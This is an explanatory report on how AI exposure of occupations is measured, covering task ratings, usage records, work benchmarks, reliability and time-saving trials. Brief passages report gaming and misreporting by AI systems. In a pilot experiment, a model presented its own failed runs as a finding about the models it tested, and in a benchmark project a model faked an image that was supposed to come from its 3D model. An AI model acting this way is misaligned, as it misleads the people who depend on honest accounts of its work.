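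Whether the new ratings are higher or lower than the old ones depends on the weight δ. The index fitted to Claude use counts more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do when δ is 0.25 or less, and fewer when δ is 0.5 or more.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle this weight. Data might show whether a tool for matching invoices exists, what it costs and how well it works. But δ expresses how much a speed-up that nobody can get yet should count as exposure today, and that depends on what the index is for. An agency choosing whom to retrain this year might reasonably set it near 0, while one planning school curricula for the 2030s might set it near 1.

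The weight δ depends on the purpose of the estimate, but once someone has chosen a purpose, evidence can help set the weight. If the aim were to predict which tasks AI will speed up within five years, δ could be the chance that someone builds the required software by then, which researchers could try to estimate.

The weight could also be chosen to match current AI use, but this gives little guidance. The correlation with recorded Claude use is highest at a weight of 0 for the plain average, 0.25 for the fitted version and 0.5 for the 2023 ratings. For the plain average, the correlation stays between 0.63 and 0.68 across the whole range of weights.

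The same experiment is also relevant to the choice of rater. When Mouchel and colleagues removed the passages, the facts about working conditions and the instruction to split up the task, the same seven models gave much higher exposure ratings. With a plain average and δ at 0.5, the number of workers above the cut-off rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. Because all three were removed together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. It is also unclear whether the lower number is more accurate, since nobody checked the labels against independent human judgments and small models' ratings may understate what larger models can do.

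### Time weights, cut-offs and the choice of index

Exposure figures also depend on how the tasks are averaged, even when the labels and δ are fixed. Mouchel and colleagues weighted each task by its approximate share of working time, based on O*NET's surveys of how often workers do it, rather than giving core tasks double weight. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to estimate the time, and neither group measured it directly.

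With equal weights, the invented clerk has a beta score of 0.4 and a zeta score of 0.6. Suppose the clerk spends 60% of the week matching invoices, 20% answering suppliers, 10% drafting reminders, and 10% on the two unexposed tasks. Weighting the tasks by time raises beta to 0.5 (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and zeta to 0.9.

The share of workers above an exposure cut-off can rise even when their average exposure falls. Among the highest-paid fifth of US workers, mean exposure is 0.498 under the 2023 ratings and 0.418 under the index fitted to Claude use, but the share in occupations above 0.5 rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Some occupations, such as market research analysts, moved from at or just above the cut-off to well above it, while others fell without affecting the count as much. Among the lowest-paid fifth, mean exposure roughly halves but the share above the cut-off drops by about nine-tenths, from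 4.7% to 0.5%, so a retraining program that used this cut-off with the fitted index would reach almost none of them.

The choice of index can matter even more. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares how seven indices relate to pay. Frey and Osborne's scores correlate negatively with wages (−0.56), so lower-paid workers look more exposed. Higher-paid workers look more exposed on the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues (+0.54) and on the scores of Eloundou and colleagues (+0.42). The brief also notes that some researchers use "exposure" to mean the risk of automation, some the potential for augmentation, and some change of any kind.

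Frank, Ahn and Moro examined a decade of AI exposure indices in their 2025 study *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*. Lund and colleagues report that the individual scores were only weakly correlated with one another, some pairs negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five established measures explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Adding this combination to a model that already included education, skills and region raised the variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%.

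The 18 points are the more informative result. A combination weighted toward the most useful scores will nearly always fit better than any one of them, at least in the data used to choose the weights, and occupations differ in unemployment for many reasons unrelated to AI. The finding is a good reason not to rely on one index, but it is weaker evidence that the combination measures exposure to AI. Some of its scores are about older machines, and a score can predict unemployment just by picking out jobs that were always less secure.

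### Are rankings more reliable than levels?

Users of exposure scores often defend them by saying that the order of occupations is stable even if the levels are not, and there is decent evidence for this. At a weight of 0.5, the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ratings across occupations, despite different raters, rubrics and instructions. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), five models applied the E0 to E3 labels to 1,605 Chinese occupations, and the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

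*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports the highest correlations between AI raters. It used a different rubric, for rating how feasible it would be to train AI to do a task through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practices and gets rewards for good results. Each model gave a task eight scores from 1 to 10 instead of one label. One score, for example, was for how easily someone could check the result. The main rater's occupation scores had correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 with those of two other models. The average levels were also close, between 29 and 33 on a scale of 100. So large disagreements between AI raters are not inevitable, and a more specific rubric may reduce them a lot.

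However, some of that agreement was easy to get. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of those in the main ratings, automatically scored zero, and the models agreed on which tasks those were about 94% of the time. Any sensible rater will also put proofreaders above stonemasons, and getting such comparisons right across hundreds of occupations produces a high correlation. Rai makes a related criticism in a 2026 paper, finding that two of the most cited indices, those of Felten and colleagues and of Eloundou and colleagues, largely capture how much mental work a job involves rather than anything specific to AI.

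Rankings are less reliable among desk jobs, where people are more likely to want an index. Yin says in the Northwestern article that the models give different answers about which jobs are most at risk and that their rankings "barely correlate". This is hard to reconcile with the correlations above. The difference in rubrics may explain some of the discrepancy, and perhaps jobs are harder to compare near the top of the rankings, where nearly all are desk jobs.

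Rankings also become unstable if only direct exposure counts (δ = 0). The rank correlation between the fitted index and the 2023 ratings then falls from 0.92 to 0.54. This is consistent with the weak agreement between people and GPT-4 on direct exposure.

Even when two indexes correlate highly overall, they can rank individual occupations in opposite order. Court reporters score 0.96 under the 2023 ratings and 0.21 under the index fitted to Claude use, while paralegals score 0.53 and 0.86. A training agency that can fund only one of these groups would choose court reporters under the first index and paralegals under the second.

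## Does recorded AI use give a better measure of exposure?

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do. With enough of these records, a researcher can check whether people use AI more for paralegals' work than for court reporters', instead of asking a rater to guess. Recorded use is good evidence of how people who already use a product work with it, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. The best-known score based on recorded use also still depends on the 2023 ratings.

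### From a conversation to an occupational score

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets about how people use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Yin and Ogut, the Index's software represents the meaning of each conversation and each O*NET task numerically, then assigns the conversation to the task closest in meaning. A second step separates automation from augmentation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest release, counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or only sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. Researchers can then average the results over the tasks in each occupation.

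Anthropic generally doesn't know what job a user has, so the occupation in these records comes from the task. In a survey linked to usage records, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. A shop owner who does the accounts with Claude would add to the recorded use for bookkeeping clerks, even if no clerk used it.

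The matching software also tends to pick generic tasks. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task "editing written materials", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. When Bick and colleagues surveyed workers instead, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in the conversation data.

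The automation label depends partly on the product. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but the median session that produces one in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, contains a single human prompt. An occupation can look more automated simply because its workers switched tools.

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to every relevant item on O*NET's list of 332 intermediate work activities, which many occupations share. They also separated the user's goal from the AI's action. For example, someone who asks for help with a faulty computer is trying to resolve a computer problem, while the AI is advising on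 the use of technology. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common.

For each occupation, they added up the following product over all its activities:

coverage × completion rate × scope × importance

Coverage is 1 if the activity accounts for at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted, as judged by another AI model. Scope is the share of conversations in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. They calculated one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then averaged the two.

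Media and communication workers scored highest among the occupational groups, at 0.38. Financial clerks, the group that includes bookkeeping clerks, scored 0.24, and forest and conservation workers scored 0.03. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, so the levels mean little on their own. The ranking agrees fairly well with the 2023 ratings (a correlation of 0.73 across occupations). But the scores hardly rise with pay (a correlation of 0.13), which disagrees with the earlier work.

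Matching conversations to activities also takes judgment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.51 between pairs of human raters and about 0.40 between the software and the humans. Much of this disagreement arises because the boundaries between activities are unclear.

Measures based on recorded AI use also disagree about paralegals. Legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, score 0.06 on the Copilot measure, the same as agricultural workers. But the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use ranks paralegals near the top.

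### Observed exposure, step by step

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines Claude's usage records with the 2023 ratings in a measure called observed exposure. The records come from August and November 2025 and include both conversations and requests that firms' own software sends to Claude through its application programming interface (API).

The invented clerk's main task is matching invoices with orders. Suppose the records contain 400 work-related uses of Claude for this task, and 60% of them are automated.

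1. **Minimum use.** A task counts only if it has at least 100 work-related observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic. Matching invoices has 400, so it passes.
2. **Feasibility filter.** The task must also have a score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. Matching invoices counts as E2 and scores exactly 0.5, so it passes again.
3. **Automation weight.** The task's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of its use. A task with only augmented use gets 0.5 and a fully automated one gets 1. Matching invoices gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
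4. **Time weighting.** The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time. Matching invoices takes 60% of the clerk's week, so it adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Suppose also that drafting reminders takes 10% of the week and has 200 recorded uses, none of them automated. It adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Answering suppliers takes 20% of the week but adds nothing because it has only 90 recorded uses. The two unexposed tasks also add nothing. The clerk's total observed exposure is 0.53. Ten more uses for answering suppliers, in a dataset of around 4 million, would raise that total to at least 0.63.

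Above the threshold, a task with 100 uses gets the same score as one with 100,000 if the automated share is the same. The formula also leaves out how often people did the task without Claude, so the clerk's invoice task could score 0.8 even if Claude handled only one invoice in a million. Steele and Cruz (2026) are therefore wrong to say, in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, that a task's score can be read as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

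Observed exposure cannot correct 2023 ratings that were too low, because tasks below the feasibility filter cannot get a positive score however much use is recorded. According to Steele and Cruz, about 44% of tasks fall below it. So far the filter discards little use, since only 3% of Claude use was for tasks that the 2023 raters had marked as unexposed, meaning they thought AI couldn't speed them up. That low share is also decent evidence for the ratings, but it could grow as AI gets further ahead of what raters imagined in 2023. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper on working conditions and exposure, rightly describes the measure as "not simply observed adoption".

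Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment calls, including how much extra weight to give automation. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternative choices, but all of those alternatives still use Claude's records.

### The gap between feasible and recorded use

The 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations within reach of AI, and 90% in office and administrative work. Observed exposure in computer and mathematical occupations was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers, at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no coverage because their tasks came up too rarely in the records. Steele and Cruz put the average across occupations at 0.08.

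The first release of the Economic Index, in 2025, showed similarly widespread but shallow use. Anthropic found that roughly 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% had it in at least three-quarters.

Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". The gap is probably real, but the 94% and 33% are on different scales. Tasks that people do with Claude's help get only half weight in the 33%, so it would stay below 94% even if people used Claude for every feasible task, unless nearly all of that use were automated. Each covered task gets a weight between 0.5 and 1, so tasks with enough recorded use took up between 33% and 66% of working time. Part of the apparent gap is therefore work done with Claude's help, which still counts as exposure under the original definition.

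The figures also describe one company's products in late 2025. People have since moved a lot of their work from chat to tools that run for hours on their own, and Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

### Scores that depend on who uses the platform

The main objection to usage-based scores is that they mix how useful AI is for an occupation's work with how many people on the platform do that work. Yin and Ogut compared each occupational group's share of conversations with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations generated 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business use through the API, but account for only 3.4% of employment. Food preparation workers generated 0.7% of conversations but account for 8.8% of employment.

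They then tested how much this matters for research on jobs. They compared more and less exposed occupations in a difference-in-differences analysis, using 13.1 million person-year records from census surveys covering 2015 to 2024. They kept the sample, method and 2023 task ratings the same and changed only the source of the usage data. Excluding the reweighted scores, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest.

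These are some of their estimates for an occupation whose exposure is one standard deviation higher:

| Exposure score | Change in employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consumer Claude use, first release | −0.12 |
| Consumer Claude use, fifth release | −0.22 |
| Observed exposure | −0.14 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 |
| Copilot | −0.19 |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |

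The first two rows cover the same vendor and the same kind of customer, fourteen months apart. Claude Code came out in between, and programmers' share of conversations rose and then partly fell back. Over the same period, 41.8% of occupations moved into a different quarter of the exposure ranking, although the overall ranking looked stable, with a correlation of 0.85.

In a separate comparison, estimates based on consumer use of Claude implied a fall in employment, while those based on business use implied a rise. This was true in all three releases that had both. The positive estimates were statistically insignificant, so the business records don't show that AI creates jobs, but they also don't show the decline found with the consumer records.

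Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the users, since both channels run the same models and matching software. That is probably a large part of the reason. But the channels also carry different kinds of work, because firms that use the API often build Claude into software that runs one task repeatedly. Yin and Ogut's analysis suggests that the mix of occupations isn't the whole explanation. Correcting for it removed about half of the variation between releases in the employment estimate, and only 15% in the labor-force participation estimate.

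The correction divides an occupation's score by its overrepresentation on the platform. If an occupation has 8% of conversations and 2% of employment, its score is divided by four. The correction shrank the employment estimate by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the overall workforce.

The 93% shows that the result depends heavily on the mix of users, but not that the true effect is close to zero, because the correction probably removes some real information too. Programmers may be overrepresented partly because each of them uses AI more, which a measure of use should pick up. In an independent survey, workers in overrepresented occupations reported using AI more at work, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39. After reweighting, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. These occupations are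 very large, but it's hard to see why the number of cashiers should make a cashier's work count as more exposed. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, assuming that the bias they can't observe runs in the same direction as the bias they can.

Yin and Ogut's results also weaken one argument for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory, who tested actual employment separately, noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Projected growth over ten years is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, whereas the 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. Reweighting cuts the relationship by 45%. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with the share of workers who say they use AI at work, occupations with more AI use had faster projected growth. Because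 the projections are forecasts, agreement with them is only mild support for a measure.

### What a low score means

Usage records are most useful for questions about active users. They show which tasks people bring to AI, how much they delegate and how both change from month to month, in far more detail than a survey could. Tomlinson and colleagues, for example, found that the number of activities making up three-quarters of users' goals rose from 20 to 28 within nine months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a similar spread, as the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of Claude.ai use in February 2026 than in November 2025. A score that counts covered tasks will rise as use spreads in this way, even if the AI hasn't improved.

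A platform's records leave out people who don't use it and work done with other vendors' tools. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who often rely on specialized legal services that Claude's records wouldn't show. Each vendor's records also cover a different part of the market. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a Microsoft study, estimates that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Steele and Cruz try to reduce these gaps by building a score from both Claude and ChatGPT data, which covers more people but still leaves out anyone who uses neither.

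Work that AI has taken over completely is even harder to detect in usage data. If the clerk's firm buys a system that matches every invoice automatically, the clerk stops asking a chatbot about invoices, so recorded use can fall when the task becomes fully automated. Anthropic's data would include the new system's requests only if the system ran on Claude through Anthropic's own API. For this reason, Yin and Ogut argue that usage data capture how AI augments current users' work more directly than how it replaces workers.

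A task can therefore score zero because the AI cannot do it, or because the law, missing software or the need for human checking keeps people from using AI for it. The task may also be so rare that it never reaches 100 observations, even if everyone who does it uses Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, which the 2023 ratings mark as fully exposed. They had not seen Claude do this, but they think the rating is correct. A pharmacy's systems and rules are a more plausible explanation for the lack of recorded use than any difficulty with the text.

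Mouchel and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted their index to Claude use. If they had treated every task with no recorded use as equally good evidence that AI can't help, their index would have reproduced the gaps in the usage data. Instead, they gave full weight to tasks with recorded use and used their seven models' ratings to judge which zeros to trust. That is sensible, but it means the index still relies on AI ratings, which usage data were supposed to replace.

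High use doesn't prove that AI does a task well, either, since people also ask for things it gets wrong. The Copilot score tries to account for this by including a completion rate. That rate has a correlation above 0.75 with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but in a later check even human judges agreed only weakly on whether a conversation had completed the user's task.

A third estimate comes from users themselves. In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 of the answers to usage records. The users' estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the 2023 ratings. Their estimates tended to be higher in occupations that scored higher on the other two measures, so all three broadly agree on which occupations are more exposed.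 The respondents were not typical workers, though. About 30% were in computer and mathematical occupations, only 12% were women, and Anthropic had left out infrequent users, who might have said that AI could do less.

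## How well does AI perform the tasks that are rated as exposed?

Neither exposure ratings nor usage records measure how well AI does the work. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving AI systems real pieces of work and asking relevant experts to grade the results. Scores have risen very quickly, and the best systems now produce acceptable work on a large share of well-specified computer tasks. But they still make enough mistakes that someone has to check their work.

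Exposure ratings estimate how much time a person could save with AI's help, whereas most of these tests measure whether AI working alone can match a professional's finished work. If an illustrator rejects an AI's drawing but reworks it in a third of the usual time, the AI has failed the test even though the task is exposed. So a low score doesn't refute a high exposure rating, though a high score supports one if the work is quick to check.

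### Three tests on real work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers the most occupations. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Professionals in each occupation wrote the tasks and produced their own versions of the work. Other professionals from the same field then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*). The score is the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

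When GDPval launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, at 47.6%. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and the top model scored roughly 74% in OpenAI's updated results. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, do not include GDPval.

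Some of the early scores may reflect presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that the models did much better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than on plain text, and suggests that neat layout influenced the graders. That is plausible, though employers also value neat layout.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the research group Scale Labs, tests AI on freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied 550 projects, and the researchers kept 240. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's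 and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. Almost half of the failures in that period involved amateurish work, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Scale Labs ranking in October with 21.25%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% in November. That is a rise from 6 to 99 of the 240 projects in just over a year.

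The rise reflects both better models and a more generous setup. The first systems could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A firm could buy the same setup, so the later scores are still real, but the 2.5% partly reflected how the researchers ran the first systems.

In late 2025, the best AI scored about 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, such as a report or a spreadsheet, whereas many RLI projects need 3D models, video or sound. RLI also leaves out a lot of ordinary work, including customer service and other work that needs direct contact with a client.

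The research group Epoch AI ran a third test on its own staff's work. Its researchers chose 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded six models by hand against the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, the leading models met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the full employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

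The items that AI misses tend to be the hard ones, so an 82% average does not mean that it can take over 82% of the work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to redo the experiment, however well written the rest of the report was.

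Epoch's test is small and covers one unusual employer, so its percentages don't carry over to other offices, but it shows what a strict employer would still send back. GDPval is the closest of the three to the exposure estimates because it covers many ordinary occupations. That breadth is an advantage for checking an estimate that covers the whole workforce. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the breadth is a mistake because AI matters most in a few fields, such as chip design. Their objection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models.

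Even GDPval gives the AI a clear assignment and the files it needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A bookkeeping clerk often has to work out what needs doing, for example by noticing that two suppliers with similar names have sent the same bill.

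### Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose an AI system matches 80% of a firm's invoices correctly. If it gets every standard invoice right and every handwritten one wrong, the clerk can leave the standard ones to the system without checking them. If it instead has a one-in-five chance of getting any given invoice wrong, the clerk has to check them all, so the system saves far less time even though its average accuracy is the same.

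Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Problems with reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

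Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, not from a sample of office work, so the failure rate on typical questions is probably lower. But the drop from about 97% to 86% matters for any task that someone repeats every day, because a system that succeeds once may fail the next day on a slightly different document.

### A process with twenty steps

Errors also accumulate when a process has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With 20 steps and 95% reliability per step, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 99% reliability per step, it is about 82%. For all 20 steps to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

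Catching errors helps a great deal. If a check catches a share d of the errors at each step, and someone corrects them before the next step, the reliability of a step becomes p + (1 − p) × d. These are the resulting chances that a 20-step process ends without an error:

| Reliability per step | No errors caught | Half caught | 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

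If an AI agent is 95% reliable, catching four-fifths of its errors does as much good as raising its reliability to 99%. The Center for AI Safety uses a form of error-checking in its RLI tests. One AI agent does the project and a second reviews it as a demanding client would. The first then revises the work until the second accepts it or the money runs out. The researchers say this improves results because the agents that do the work tend to overrate it.

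But AI reviewers miss many errors too. The Center also built an automated judge for RLI projects and tuned it to match human grading of earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so people had rejected at least about two-thirds of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Hong similarly found that models rated their own output above better human work. A check by a similar AI system can therefore have a much lower d than its designers expect, because it shares the weaknesses of the system it checks.

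The assumption of independent steps is also often wrong. If an AI system cannot read one supplier's invoices, it may fail at all 20 steps for that supplier and at none for the others. If failures always coincided in this way, the whole process would succeed 95% of the time instead of 36%. RLI gives some evidence against the simple formula. If every extra hour of work added an independent chance of failure, AI should do worse on longer projects, but the Center found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. The models it tested could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The type of work seems to matter more than the number of steps, at least across projects as varied as these.

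### Checking cost

Checking takes time, and a draft that arrives in five minutes may not shorten the task by much. The researchers behind GDPval estimated the effect. On average, a professional needed about 404 minutes to do a task and about 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Suppose the professional asks the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

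time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the AI's time, R is the reviewing time, w is the share of results that are good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 5 minutes and w about 0.39:

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than the professional, but the whole task took only 11% less time. If w rises to 0.74, about the score of the model that later led GDPval, and the other numbers stay the same, the task takes about 219 minutes. That saves 46% of the time, slightly less than the 50% needed for the task to count as exposed. Reaching 50% requires a w of about 0.78. Even a perfect AI would save no more than 72% if the professional still reviewed everything.

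The formula can underestimate the time saved, because people can often repair a poor draft instead of starting again. It can also overestimate it, because it assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a bad result. Reviewing may also get harder as AI improves. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says that the remaining weaknesses of the newest models are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. A clerk can spot an invented invoice number by looking it up, but has no equally quick way to tell that a summary left out an important fact. Unreliable output is one reason that pilots stop. Whether the time saved is worth the money also depends on wages and software costs.

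### Trials that measured time

Randomized trials avoid these assumptions by timing people who work with and without AI. The best-known early trials found large time savings. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced better work. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster. Both trials are weak evidence about AI in 2026 because they used models that are now obsolete and tested them on small, self-contained tasks that are quick to check.

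METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result with harder work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

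Checking the AI's output caused part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their code extremely well, so the AI had less to add. The gap between the real and perceived effects is the most useful finding for judging other evidence, because surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them rely on the same kind of perception.

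METR began a larger trial in late 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI presumably helped a lot with those. METR concluded that AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but its data were too weak to show by how much. The 19% slowdown in the first trial was therefore a sound result for early 2025, but it is wrong to cite it as a fact about current tools.

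AI has saved less time in ordinary office work than in the early experiments. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

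All of these trials used AI much weaker than the models of November 2026. Recruiting people and timing their work takes months, and the best RLI score roughly doubled in the last few months of 2026.

### Which 2023 ratings are now too low?

Lund and colleagues estimate that the most capable models now score about 26% higher than GPT-4, the model the 2023 ratings assumed, on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. That percentage means little because the index has no natural zero, and it is much smaller than the rise on RLI, from 2.5% to 41.3%.

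The ratings for direct exposure (E1) are the most outdated. Ordinary chatbots now include much of what counted as added software in 2023, so many tasks labeled E2 or E3 belong in E1, and the estimate that about 15% of tasks are directly exposed is too low.

Ratings for work inside business software are probably too low as well. AutomationBench, a test by the automation company Zapier, gives an AI agent a typical office request in a small simulated company with email, customer records and spreadsheets. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that the score depends only on whether the company's data end up correct, so a convincing reply earns no credit. Fable 5 scored 17.4%, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% in November 2026, just behind a Google model at 53.9%. Software that can do this work, which raters in 2023 could only imagine, now exists but still fails almost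 half of the simulated tasks.

Some ratings of design, video, sound and 3D work are probably also too low. Raters in 2023 imagined a system that could at most handle images, but current agents operate professional design software, and evaluators accept a growing share of the agents' work.

It is less clear whether AI is improving evenly across tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. It finds that AI has mostly improved continuously and across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. The recent jumps on RLI don't necessarily contradict this. A project passes only if the whole product is acceptable, so steady gains in quality can leave the score near zero for a long time, then raise it quickly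 when many projects become acceptable at about the same time. Epoch AI saw this happen with basic chart-making, one of its own tasks, which it dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got the chart right on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

The broadest 2023 score, zeta, has less room to rise among desk jobs because it already counted nearly all computer work as exposed. These tests give no reason to raise the ratings for physical or face-to-face work, such as carrying cash to the bank. They also cannot provide a corrected figure for the whole economy, because nobody has yet run current AI systems on all of the roughly 19,000 O*NET tasks and timed people doing those tasks with AI help.

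## When does it pay to automate an exposed task?

An AI system that does a task well can still cost more than the work it saves. A firm has to build the system, pay for each use and pay people to check the output. Automating a task pays when the time saved in a year is worth more than the system costs in that year:

cases × (minutes saved − minutes of checking) × wage per minute > running cost + yearly share of building cost

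The cost of building the AI system includes integration, the work of connecting it to the firm's other software. The condition applies to augmentation as well as automation, because it depends only on how much time the system saves people.

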